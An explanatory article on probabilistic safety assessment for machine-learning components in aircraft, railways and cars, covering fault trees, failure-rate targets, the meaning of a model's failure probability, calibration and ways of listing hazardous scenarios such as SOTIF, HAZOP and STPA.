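# Probabilistic Safety Assessment of Machine-Learning Components: Events, Probabilities, Harm and Safety Reserves

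## What is a probabilistic safety assessment?

A probabilistic safety assessment is a structured estimate of how much harm a machine will cause, and how often. Engineers list the ways the machine can hurt people, estimate how often each will happen, judge how bad the outcome would be, and compare the result with a limit that a regulator accepts. The nuclear, aviation and rail industries all use some form of it. It is only one part of the case for safety. In the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), estimating likelihood and consequence is the second of eight steps in a functional safety assessment. Hazard analysis comes before it, and design, testing, maintenance and certification come after.

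Engineers first developed these methods for pumps, relays and wiring, and later extended them to computers that follow instructions a person wrote. Manufacturers now want to install functions that a model learns from examples, such as using a camera to spot an obstacle on the track or a no-entry sign beside a taxiway. A learned component is a part of a system that consists of one or more such models and the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. Such components fit poorly into the assessment, and understanding why requires knowing how the assessment works without them.

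### Three questions

Probabilistic safety assessment uses a definition of risk from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), two consultants who worked on nuclear power. Their paper, *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? Each set of answers makes one line of a table, with a scenario s, its probability p and its consequence x. The risk is the whole table, written as the set of triplets R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}.

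Kaplan and Garrick preferred to describe risk as probability *and* consequence, because they thought the shorthand people often use, "probability times consequence", was misleading. Multiplication makes a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single death, and hardly anyone regards the two as equivalent. The European Union Agency for Railways' one-line glossary entry, *Risk*, also keeps probability and consequence separate, listing both the frequency of harmful accidents and incidents and the severity of the harm.

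Kaplan and Garrick also distinguished risk from hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is large in a rowboat but small in a liner.

They distinguish a frequency, which could be counted over many repeated trials, from a probability, which measures how confident a person is, given what that person knows. An engineer can therefore be 90% confident that a valve sticks no more than once in ten thousand hours, and a full analysis should report both figures. Because no list of scenarios is ever complete, they also add a line labelled "other", with its own probability, for scenarios nobody has thought of.

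### Fault, error and failure

To answer the first question, engineers need terms for things going wrong. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) takes its terms from the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie. Engineers and researchers from Airbus, Thales, Renault, the French railway SNCF and seven other organisations wrote this white paper. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong internal state, and a failure is a departure from correct service. Suppose a programmer confuses miles with kilometres, and a train's computer holds a wrong speed as a result. The confusion is the fault and the wrong speed is the error. If the wrong speed makes the train brake too late, that is a failure. If another routine overwrites the wrong speed before anything uses it, the error does not lead to a failure.

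Safety engineers don't all use these terms this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which explains the FAA's rule for the systems of large aeroplanes, uses "error" to mean a mistake by a pilot, mechanic or developer. Laprie would have called most of those mistakes faults.

### How an aircraft gets its numbers

The work starts with a functional hazard assessment, before the details of the design are settled. Analysts take each function of the aircraft, such as braking or showing the altitude, and ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked incorrectly. A blank altimeter is a nuisance that the crew can see, but one that shows the wrong height without warning may kill everyone on board. The analysts also consider the phase of flight, the weather and how busy the pilots would be.

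The outcome is a list of failure conditions, the aviation term for hazardous states of the aircraft to which one or more failures contribute. Analysts put each one in a severity class, and neither the list nor the classes come from a calculation. The FAA describes this step as "necessarily qualitative" and relies on experienced judgement to make it complete.

Numbers enter with the class. Each one has a quantitative safety objective, the highest acceptable average probability per flight hour:

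| Severity | Typical effect | Objective per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins; passengers in distress, possibly injured | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

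A fifth class, for conditions with no effect on safety, has no limit. The FAA gives the figure for minor conditions only as a reference and does not ask manufacturers to calculate anything.

The average is taken over a whole fleet. Engineers divide the number of times they expect the condition to occur during the lives of all aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. If a thousand aircraft each fly 90,000 hours, they fly 90 million hours in total, and a condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour would be expected to occur 0.09 times. The chance that it happens even once in the fleet is below one in ten. This is roughly the meaning of "extremely improbable", the rule's verbal standard for catastrophic conditions.

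The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour rests partly on guesswork. By the FAA's account, the British authority that was certifying Concorde in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA keeps the number because aircraft designed to it, under rules that also impose many other requirements, have turned out acceptably safe. It says the figures are not accident-rate goals.

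### A fault tree with three events

An objective applies to the whole aircraft, so engineers have to work out what each part must do to meet it. They usually do this with a fault tree, a diagram that shows the failure condition at the top and, below it, the combinations of smaller events that would cause it. An "and" gate joins events that must all occur, and an "or" gate joins events when any one of them is enough.

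Imagine an aircraft that cannot survive the loss of all hydraulic pressure. It has a main pump and a standby pump, and both draw on one tank. With invented figures, there are three basic events:

- **A:** the main pump stops, with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour.
- **B:** the standby pump has already failed without anyone noticing, with a probability of 1 in 1,000.
- **C:** the shared tank leaks dry, with a probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

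Pressure disappears if A and B coincide, or if C happens. Engineers multiply through the "and" gate and, since the numbers are small, simply add through the "or" gate:

P(top) ≈ P(A) × P(B) + P(C) = 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

The two pumps on their own would just meet the objective for a catastrophic condition. (The FAA uses the same two figures, 10⁻⁶ and 1 in 1,000, in its guidance on hidden failures.) The tank makes the result a hundred times worse, and improving the pumps will not help.

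Suppose the designers fit a far better tank, with a leak probability of 10⁻¹⁰. The total falls to 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, which is close enough to the limit because the FAA tolerates a factor of three for probabilities this small. The design still fails, because no single failure, however improbable, may cause a catastrophic condition. This rule predates the probability limits and takes precedence over them. The leak is a single failure, so the designers need a second tank.

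The multiplication also assumes that the pumps fail independently. If the same dirty fluid can wreck both, the chance of losing both may be nearly as high as the chance of losing one, which would remove nearly all of the thousandfold benefit. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The FAA treats any set of failures that cannot be shown to be independent as a single failure.

Engineers can also work down the fault tree to give each part a share of the safety objective. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for a system that alerts pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears a no-entry sign. Losing the alert is a minor failure condition because the pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so the objective is 10⁻³ per flight hour. In the system's fault tree, the share for signs that the learned component misses is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An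 average flight passes two signs, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

### Why ordinary software has a level instead of a rate

A fault tree needs a probability for the event at the bottom of every branch. For a pump, the manufacturer can estimate this by running a large batch and counting the breakdowns. Conventional software has no comparable test, because it does not wear out and its failures come from mistakes in specification, design or coding. Testing every state of a complex system to find these mistakes is impossible.

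Aviation deals with this by regulating how software is developed. The development assurance level, from E up to A, sets how rigorously a team must write requirements, trace them, review them and test against them. As Pai explains, the standards for airborne software deliberately avoid failure probabilities, and engineers have applied the numerical objectives to hardware alone. Both the level and the numerical objective depend on severity, so a function whose failure would be catastrophic gets the most demanding of each. But Level A is not a measured rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and nobody has to show that it is equivalent to one.

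### The railway version

European railways follow similar steps under different names, and they do not always need numbers. Delseny and colleagues describe three ways a railway may show that a risk is acceptable. It can follow a recognised code of practice. It can compare the new system with a similar one already in use and show that the change makes nothing worse, a principle the French call GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*). Or it can analyse the risk explicitly, in words or in figures.

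In a numerical analysis, engineers identify a hazard and set a tolerable hazard rate, the highest frequency per hour at which they will allow it to arise. For example, a driverless train might continue towards an obstacle without braking. The tolerable rate for this hazard might be once in a hundred million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. If a failure of either the detection function or the braking command would create the hazard, engineers must divide that rate between them, perhaps allowing 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. They then assign each function a safety integrity level, the railway counterpart of the development assurance level. The levels run from 1 to 4, and a lower tolerable rate requires a higher level and stricter development.

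For a long time each country could choose its own rates, which made it hard to sell a train approved in one country to another. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) added shared "harmonised design targets" to Regulation 402/2013, the European Union's common method for assessing railway risk. If the failure of a function could credibly lead, without any further failure, to an accident that involves a large number of people and causes multiple deaths, the target is 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour. If the accident would typically affect very few people and kill at least one, the target is 10⁻⁷.

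Once engineers have demonstrated that a system meets one of these targets, they need not reduce that risk any further, and another member state cannot ordinarily ask for more before it recognises the approval. The European Commission limits the targets to electrical, electronic and programmable systems and does not allow their use as targets for a national railway as a whole. It permits a weaker target where a barrier outside the system makes up the difference. For the driverless train, a fence along the line could be such a barrier if the railway can show how much it reduces the risk. As in aviation, the developer must meet the target and also control mistakes in specification and design through processes that match it.

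The two figures of 10⁻⁹ are limits on different things. In aviation, the limit applies to a hazardous state of the whole aircraft, averaged over the flying hours of a fleet, while on the railway it applies to the failure of one function per hour of operation.

### How a model learns, and how its makers score it

A learned component shares features with both hardware, which is assigned a failure rate, and software, which is assigned a level. It is software, but it has an error rate that anyone with enough labelled examples can estimate. To understand what that rate measures, one has to know how the model was developed.

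The usual method is supervised learning. For an obstacle detector, engineers collect images of track, and people label each one "person" or "clear". The model is a mathematical function f with adjustable numbers, millions of them in a large neural network. It takes an image X and returns an answer f(X). A loss function L compares this answer with the label Y and returns a number, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training adjusts the numbers in the model until the average loss over the training images is low. Delseny and colleagues consider only models that finish learning before they enter service, so the numbers stay fixed from then on.

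What the engineers would like to know is the statistical risk, the average loss over every image the model could meet, each weighted by how likely it is to turn up:

R(f) = E[L(f(X), Y)].

Nobody can compute it, because nobody has the full distribution of images. They can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the n examples they do have:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ L(f(Xᵢ), Yᵢ).

Empirical risk on the training images understates the model's statistical risk, because the model was fitted to those images. Engineers therefore hold back a separate test set. If the model gets 12 of 2,000 unseen images wrong, its empirical risk is 0.006. This approximates the statistical risk only if the test images are independent draws from the same distribution as the images the model will process in use, which is hard to ensure.

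Even the best possible model will have some loss. In thick fog, for example, two identical grey images may have different true labels, and no function can get both right. Statisticians call the lowest loss that any model could reach the Bayes risk. Delseny and colleagues attribute any further loss to three sources: the family of functions may be too simple for the task (approximation error), the training set is only a sample (estimation error), and the training procedure may fail to find the best function available (optimisation error).

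### The same words in two professions

"Error" and "risk" each have one meaning in statistics and another in safety assessment. Delseny and colleagues added footnotes warning readers that the statistical terms are unrelated to the safety terms.

An error in machine learning is a gap between an output and the truth, and it is not necessarily a failure. Pai's sign detector confirms a sign when enough images in a run of twelve contain a detection, so it can misread one image and still raise the alert on time. A system can also fail without such an error, for example if the model reads every image correctly but the camera's cable comes loose.

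The confusion over "risk" is more dangerous, because both professions read a low figure as good news. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test images show a person on the track. One model misses 50 of the people and never raises a false alarm. Another detects all 100 but brakes unnecessarily 50 times. With the simple loss above, both have an empirical risk of 0.005. A safety engineer would call the first model lethal and expect the second to cause delays and perhaps a few minor injuries. The calculation leaves out severity. It also leaves out time, since 0.005 is a rate per image, while the objectives for aircraft and trains are rates per hour.

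The word "probability" can also mislead. A classifier may give its answer a score of 0.97, and such scores follow the mathematical rules of probability, but Delseny and colleagues caution that reading the score as confidence is usually wrong unless someone has checked it against real outcomes.

### What the white paper asked

Delseny and colleagues asked whether the established assessment could cover learned components at all. They presented their chapter on probability as work in progress, warned that it probably contained inaccuracies, and ended it with a list of open challenges.

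The first repeats Kaplan and Garrick's three questions with one amendment. It asks how engineers can identify all the possible events, "not only failures", and estimate the probability and harm of each. The amendment matters because a learned component can cause an accident while every part of it works as built. For example, a low sun behind a man in a pale coat may be enough to cause one. Standard fault trees start from things that break, so they can miss such accidents.

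Other items on the list concern measurement. Delseny and colleagues asked for loss functions that reflect safety by penalizing a missed person more than a needless stop. They also asked how to infer a model's performance in operation from its performance on a dataset, and how to bound the difference between the two in practice.

The remaining challenge is to define risk so that it can express a safety reserve, which is a deliberate excess of capacity over expected need. Engineers state this reserve as a ratio, the safety factor, or as a difference, the safety margin. The FAA counts margins among the basic techniques of safe design, as an allowance for undefined or unforeseen adverse conditions. For a steel bracket, a reserve can simply mean designing it to carry twice its maximum expected load. Delseny and colleagues left open what the equivalent would be for a model that processes images.

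## Can a learned function have a failure probability?

Aviation engineers assign failure rates to pumps and assurance levels to programs because the two fail in different ways. A trained model does not fit neatly into either category.

### Random and systematic failures

Two pumps from the same batch, doing the same work, will break down on different days. Nobody can predict either date, but over thousands of pumps the breakdowns occur at a steady rate. Engineers call these failures random. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021), a survey, follows IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, in defining a random failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from some form of degradation, such as ageing.

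By contrast, a program that confuses miles with kilometres will do so every time it gets the same input. Engineers call such failures systematic. Delseny and colleagues quote the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, which defines a systematic failure as one with a definite cause that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures can remove. The standard requires engineers to deal with random and systematic failures in hardware, but only with systematic failures in software.

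A trained model that no longer learns seems to behave like software in this respect, since it gives the same answer whenever it receives exactly the same image. If it misses a man in a pale coat against a low sun, it will miss him every time the camera delivers that image. This suggests that a learned component should have an assurance level and no failure rate. The medical survey tends toward this view. It treats biased datasets and fragile models as systematic errors, much like ordinary bugs, while noting that IEC 61508 does not address machine learning explicitly.

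### Pai's definition

Pai agrees that the model is deterministic and gives it a failure probability anyway. The argument has four steps:

1. After training, the model is a fixed function f, so its answer to an input x never changes.
2. Every possible input therefore belongs permanently to one of two groups, those the model gets right and those it gets wrong. Write 1_f(x) = 1 if the answer to x is wrong, and 0 if it is right.
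3. Nobody knows which input will come next, but each one turns up with some long-run frequency, Pr(x).
4. The failure probability is the total frequency of the inputs in the wrong group:

P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) × Pr(x), summed over all inputs x.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a camera on a train could only ever deliver five different images:

| Image | Share of all images | Model's answer |
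|---|---|---|
| Clear track, dry weather | 0.700 | Right |
| Clear track, rain | 0.250 | Right |
| Person, ordinary daylight | 0.040 | Right |
| Clear track, shadow shaped like a person | 0.008 | Wrong |
| Person in front of a low sun | 0.002 | Wrong |

The failure probability is 0.008 + 0.002 = 0.01, although only the order in which the images arrive is random. The figure also depends on what counts as a failure. If only a missed person counts, it falls to 0.002 per image. Among the images that show a person, the model misses one in 21. Pai avoids this ambiguity by considering only scenes that contain a no-entry sign, so that every error is a miss.

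The same model would have a failure probability of 0.018 on a line where people stand in front of a low sun five times as often. The probability depends on both the model and its surroundings, and Pai treats it as constant only while the mix of inputs stays stable. Hardware failure rates also depend on surroundings, and *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) suggests handling this dependence the way engineers handle parts that fail at different rates at different temperatures.

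Pai then proves that, for a model choosing between two answers, this failure probability is exactly the statistical risk, or generalisation error, under the simple zero-one loss:

R(f) = Σₓ Σᵧ 1_f(x) × Pr(x, y) = Σₓ 1_f(x) × Pr(x) = P(failure).

The middle step sums over the labels y, which is possible because 1_f(x) depends only on the input. The proof is little more than a change of notation, but it shows that machine-learning researchers already know how to estimate the quantity a safety engineer wants for the fault tree. The equality depends on the loss. If the loss is 100 for a missed person and 1 for a false alarm, the average loss in the table is 0.208, which may be a sensible measure of harm but is no longer a probability.

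The formula also assumes that each input has one right answer, but identical grey images taken in thick fog can have different right answers. Replacing the 1 or 0 for each input with the fraction of occasions on which the function's answer is wrong removes this assumption, and the equality still holds.

Using this definition, Pai includes the learned component's poor performance in the fault tree as a basic event. This departs from recommended practice, which allows only hardware failures as basic events. Pai follows the usual practice of leaving mistakes in the conventional software around the model out of the tree. Pai expects regulators to require both a numerical objective and an assurance level for learned components.

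### An older quarrel about software

Pai's formula doesn't depend on how f was produced, so it would work equally well for a program that a person wrote. Engineers have argued for decades about assigning failure probabilities to such programs. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* describes treating each run of a program as a Bernoulli trial, an operation with two possible outcomes and a fixed chance of success, like drawing a ball from an urn. The idea is more than forty years old, and assessors have used it successfully on the protection systems of British nuclear power plants. An annex to IEC 61508 also relies on it.

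Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, attacked the use of statistics for random hardware failures to predict software failures. They noted that IEC 61508 accepts such methods while DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, rejects them. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that their examples don't meet the conditions for a Bernoulli process. Littlewood and Strigini, in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, welcomed the debate but defended probabilistic evaluation as particularly important where a failure could have massive consequences.

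The conditions also matter for learned components. The trials should be independent, but successive images from one camera are not, because an image on which the model fails is usually followed by a similar one. Pai assumes independence when setting requirements for the model, but says that engineers must not assume it when verifying that the model meets them.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) makes a broader objection. It argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does nothing to uncover the design flaws behind systematic failures. The second point is fair, since a failure probability of 0.01 does not reveal that the failures occur when the sun is low. But engineers still need a pump's failure rate, even though it does not reveal which seal is weak either.

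*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives what seems to be the best reason to estimate a failure probability for a learned function. Safety standards set a probabilistic target for a whole safety function, such as an emergency shutdown. Any systematic fault that remains in the software adds to the function's real failure rate, even if the calculation omits it. Engineers can hope that careful development has left few such faults in conventional software, but they can be nearly sure that some remain in a learned component, so omitting them is harder to justify.

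### Are a model's errors random as well?

Delseny and colleagues also conclude that a learned component's specification should include an acceptable error rate, as a hardware component's does, but by a different argument. They argue that all machine-learning models are stochastic and therefore suffer random errors as well as systematic ones. They connect this with the statistical concepts of bias and variance. Bias is error from wrong assumptions in the learning method, such as fitting a straight line to a curve. Variance is error from sensitivity to the particular training set. For example, training the same network on a different 10,000 images from the same railway produces a slightly different model with slightly different mistakes. Delseny and colleagues conclude that current software standards do not suit learned software.

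This seems to contradict Pai, who calls the model's errors systematic. It also seems to contradict Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from two helicopter makers and an avionics company, who write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that learned outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable".

The disagreement is mostly about where the probability comes from. Variance describes the randomness in the process that produces a model. Once engineers freeze the model, that process is over and every aircraft carries the same model. Delseny and colleagues themselves define random errors as the different values that appear when someone repeats the same measurement, and a frozen model given the same image shows no such differences. The uncertainty that remains in service is mainly about which inputs will arrive, and Pai locates the probability there.

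The distinction does matter when engineers retrain the model. Retraining produces a new function with its own set of inputs that it gets wrong, so engineers need a new failure probability for it, whereas they can reuse the old pumps' failure rate for a new pump from an unchanged production line.

### Errors that engineers already know about

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jens Braband of Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland examine the same question for railways. They treat a learned component as having a failure probability and propose giving it part of the budget for dangerous random failures. At the lowest safety integrity level, for example, a function that acts only on demand may fail on at most one demand in ten, and they split this equally, with 0.05 each for the hardware and the algorithm. At the highest level, the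 whole budget is one failure in 10,000 demands.

Braband and Schäbe doubt whether anyone can find out what the probability is. They illustrate the problem with four small datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. All four have nearly the same summary statistics and the same best-fitting straight line. The line suits the points in one dataset, but in another the points follow a curve. In the remaining two, a single stray point either tilts the line or determines it completely. Someone who saw only the statistics would trust all four lines equally. They conclude that the type of model must be correct for the problem, that the training data must represent real operation, and that engineers need a way to detect outliers. They add that counting errors is not enough, because some errors matter more than others.

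Pai could correctly answer that a failure probability exists whether or not anyone can measure it, but that is not much help to an engineer who has to write a figure in a fault tree. He has a better reply to the demand for a correct model, because his formula does not require one. A badly chosen model gets more inputs wrong, and a test on fresh images would reveal those errors. The demand for representative data is harder to answer, since an unrepresentative test measures the wrong frequencies.

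Braband and Schäbe (2022), in *Anwendung Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bahntechnik für sicherheitsrelevante Anwendungen*, ask whether a railway may put a system into service knowing that it reacts wrongly to certain inputs. A model that makes an error during validation will make the same error whenever the same data recur, and probably when similar data do. The railway could exclude those inputs and anything resembling them, or insist on a validation without errors, but then an error might still appear during trial running or in operation. They conclude that railways will probably have to tolerate some errors, and with them a certain hazard rate.

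Pai's formula can include a known error, which contributes the frequency of the inputs that trigger it. Engineers can also retrain the model or restrict its use, and then measure again. But most people would distinguish a known failure from an unknown one, and the formula cannot. A manufacturer may know that one pump in a million will fail without knowing which, whereas a railway that knows its trains cannot detect people on a particular curve at sunset also knows where somebody may die. Leaving that curve as it is would be hard to defend, even if the average over the whole network comfortably met the target.

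### Frequency or degree of belief

Pai defines the failure probability as the share of wrong answers in an endless run of inputs. This is the frequentist reading, which matches what Kaplan and Garrick called a frequency. The subjective or Bayesian reading matches what they called a probability. It is a person's degree of belief, and it changes as evidence comes in.

Delseny and colleagues observe that the frequentist reading works well for events common enough to count, such as breakdowns in a large test of identical parts. It is impractical for very rare events. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to complete the billion hours in which an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour is expected once. Even in classical assessments, engineers estimate the probability of such events by counting the failures of parts and combining them using assumptions about how failures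 spread through the system, so the result is partly a measurement and partly a judgement. Delseny and colleagues think the subjective reading is the most appropriate for safety analysis, and they want every assessment to state which reading it uses.

An analysis can use both readings, as Kaplan and Garrick recommended, by attaching a degree of confidence to the model's unknown frequency of failure. If the component may fail once in a hundred demands, tests can measure the frequency accurately and the choice of reading hardly matters. For a component that may fail once in a billion demands, the figure engineers give can only express a belief about that frequency.

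Braband and Schäbe's worked example shows how easily the two become mixed. A device sorts objects into "left" and "right" by comparing one measurement with a cut-off z. For objects that belong on the left, the measurements follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, so the chance of sending one to the right is

α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The engineers know m and σ only from a sample. They therefore use a pessimistic bound for each, and each bound has a chance γ of being wrong. Braband and Schäbe require α + 2γ to stay within the algorithm's budget of 0.05, for instance with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

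Here α is a frequency, the share of left-hand objects that would go the wrong way if the bounds were the true values. γ is not a frequency, because the true mean is fixed and does not violate its bound for only 1.25% of future objects. Braband and Schäbe point out that reading γ as the probability of a wrong bound requires a Bayesian interpretation, with a suitable prior for m and σ. The sum is best understood as a cautious degree of belief that the next object will go the wrong way.

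### Why the model's own score will not do

A classifier's score of 0.97 does not mean a 3% chance of failure. The score usually comes from a formula called softmax, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each number from the network's last layer, then divides each result by their total. If the last layer gives 4.0 for "clear" and 0.5 for "person", the score for "clear" is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e^0.5) ≈ 0.97. Scores calculated this way are always positive and add up to 1, whatever the image shows. Delseny and colleagues note that people can construct adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model give a wrong answer with a very high score.

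Engineers can check a model's scores against outcomes on labelled images held out from training and validation. The scores are calibrated if the model is right on about 90% of the answers it scores at 0.90, and likewise at other levels. Delseny and colleagues also point to conformal prediction, which works on an already trained model. In a common version, engineers use the held-out images to find a cut-off that the true label's score reaches in, say, 95% of cases. In service, the system returns every label whose score reaches the cut-off. For a doubtful image, it may return both "clear" and "person".

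Even a calibrated score differs from Pai's failure probability, because it applies only to answers with that score, while his figure covers everything the component will encounter. Suppose a calibrated model scores 9,000 answers at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.90. Engineers should expect about 90 errors in the larger group and 100 in the smaller one, or a failure probability of 0.019 per image. They can calculate this figure only if they know how often each score occurs in service, and it still does not separate missed people from false alarms.

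## Can every relevant event be listed?

A fault tree contains only the events that its analysts thought to include. Leaving an event out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, and the calculation does not reveal the omission. Engineers can identify failures of pumps and relays by going through the parts list and asking how each part breaks, but this method misses the accidents that a learned component can cause while working as built.

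### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Aviation engineers distinguish failures from events. Delseny and colleagues, following ARP4761, the industry's guide to safety assessment, define an event as an occurrence whose origin is distinct from the aircraft, such as icing, a gust or a lightning strike. Learned components make more of these events dangerous. Glare that a pilot would squint through can hide another aircraft from a camera. A learned component can also mislabel an object missing from its training set, such as a sofa on the track, or fail to label it.

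An output can also meet its specification and still mislead the crew. Suppose a traffic detector is specified to announce only the nearest aircraft. It does this correctly, but the pilots assume there are no others and turn towards a second aircraft. All of these are operational events, meaning anything that happens in use and can lead to harm, whether or not a part has failed.

The car industry has a standard for this kind of accident, ISO 21448 (2022), which covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It complements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), ISO 21448 applies to systems that are free of the faults covered by ISO 26262 but can still behave dangerously. A function may perceive its surroundings wrongly, cope badly with changes in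 the weather or the sensor signal, or do something people don't expect. According to the standard, these causes are especially relevant to machine learning.

Its central term is functional insufficiency, a limitation of a function that can cause harm even when nothing is broken. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes two types, incomplete requirements and technical limitations. The detector that announces only the nearest aircraft is an example of the first type, called an insufficiency of specification. A model that cannot detect a man in front of a low sun has the second type, a performance insufficiency.

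Neither does any harm until particular circumstances arise, which the standard calls a triggering condition. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on AI in driving automation, the triggering condition activates the insufficiency in one element of the system, that element produces a dangerously wrong output, and the output contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. On the railway, the low sun would be the triggering condition, "track clear" would be the wrong output, and the train's failure to brake would be the hazardous behaviour.

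*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) objects that these definitions are circular. ISO 21448 defines triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies by their contribution to hazardous behaviour, but explains hazardous behaviour as the result of a triggering condition activating a functional insufficiency. Analysts therefore need an independent idea of which behaviour is dangerous, which they usually get from a hazard analysis.

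The terms also overlap with those in the previous section. Pai counts every wrong answer as a failure, so he would count missing the man as one, while a SOTIF analyst would trace the miss to a performance insufficiency. The miss belongs on the list under either term. The case of the misled pilots is easier to overlook because the detector never gave a wrong answer.

### Known and unknown scenarios

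ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the engineers know about them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Clear track in daylight | Person in front of a low sun |
| **Unknown** | Harmless situations nobody has considered | Dangerous situations nobody has considered |

Nobody can give an example for the bottom right cell, because naming a scenario makes it known. Engineers evaluate known hazardous scenarios one by one and change the function where the risk is too high. They have to use statistical testing to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is low enough.

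*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes the overall goal as reducing the number of known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that the size of each group is a count of scenarios, not a measure of risk. The number is therefore a poor guide to safety, since eliminating ninety-nine rare scenarios may improve safety less than eliminating one common one.

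The standard also warns engineers against treating a scenario and its triggering condition as independent. Suppose the sun is low for 5% of a line's operating hours, and somebody is on the track in 0.1% of them. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 0.005% of hours. But if half of the hours with somebody on the track occur when the sun is low, because people take a short cut home at sunset, the two coincide in 0.05% of hours, ten times as often. An analyst who lists "low sun" and "person on track" as separate events can still badly misjudge how often they occur together.

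### How engineers make the list

The usual starting point in aviation is the function. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, apply a functional hazard assessment to a camera system that detects other aircraft. They come from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and Daedalean, the Swiss company that developed the detector. They divide the system into five functions: detecting aircraft, tracking them, monitoring itself, communicating with the rest of the aircraft, and predicting and avoiding collisions. For detection and tracking, they ask what happens if the output disappears or is wrong, whether anyone receives a warning, and whether another aircraft poses a threat at the time. The severity depends heavily on the answers:

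| Condition | System advises a pilot | Aircraft flies itself |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, with a warning | Minor | Minor; hazardous if there is a threat |
| Loss, no warning, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
| Loss, no warning, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Wrong output that someone or something notices | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong output that goes unnoticed | Major; hazardous if there is a threat | Catastrophic |

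This method is good at finding effects, even those of a detector that works when it should be off. The system is supposed to stop issuing alerts below 300 feet. If it doesn't, traffic on the ground can set off alerts during take-off or landing, when the crew is busiest. Cima and colleagues class that as major.

It is much weaker on causes. Elsewhere in the same report, Cima and colleagues mention a network that consistently detected traffic cones as helicopters. "Wrong output that goes unnoticed" covers this mistake, but a list of functions would not lead an analyst to think of traffic cones. In a study for the FAA of a system that aligns aircraft with a runway, Paul, Prince and colleagues use safety assessments at several levels to find failure conditions that come from the nature of machine learning.

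The severity classes also depend on assumptions about people. Cima and colleagues assume that pilots with the detector stay as alert to other traffic as they were without it. If pilots come to rely on the detector and look out of the window less, an unannounced loss may be more severe than the table shows.

Guide words offer a more mechanical way to search. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which engineers first used in chemical plants, a team combines each flow in the system with words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than". SHARD, a version for software, uses prompts such as omission, commission, early and late. For an alert about a no-entry sign, these prompts give a missing alert, an alert without a sign, and an alert that comes too late for the aircraft to stop. A team that considers only "works" and "doesn't work" could easily miss the last one. But guide words describe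 departures from what the designers intended, so they are little help when the intention itself is wrong, as with the detector that announces only the nearest aircraft.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts instead from how a system is controlled. Analysts draw the loop that connects a controller, the machine it controls and the sensors that report back. They then ask when giving or withholding each command would be dangerous. Failing to brake can be dangerous, for example, as can braking at the wrong moment or releasing the brakes too soon. The analysts trace each dangerous case back to possible causes, such as incorrect information about the track ahead, which can arise even when no component has failed.

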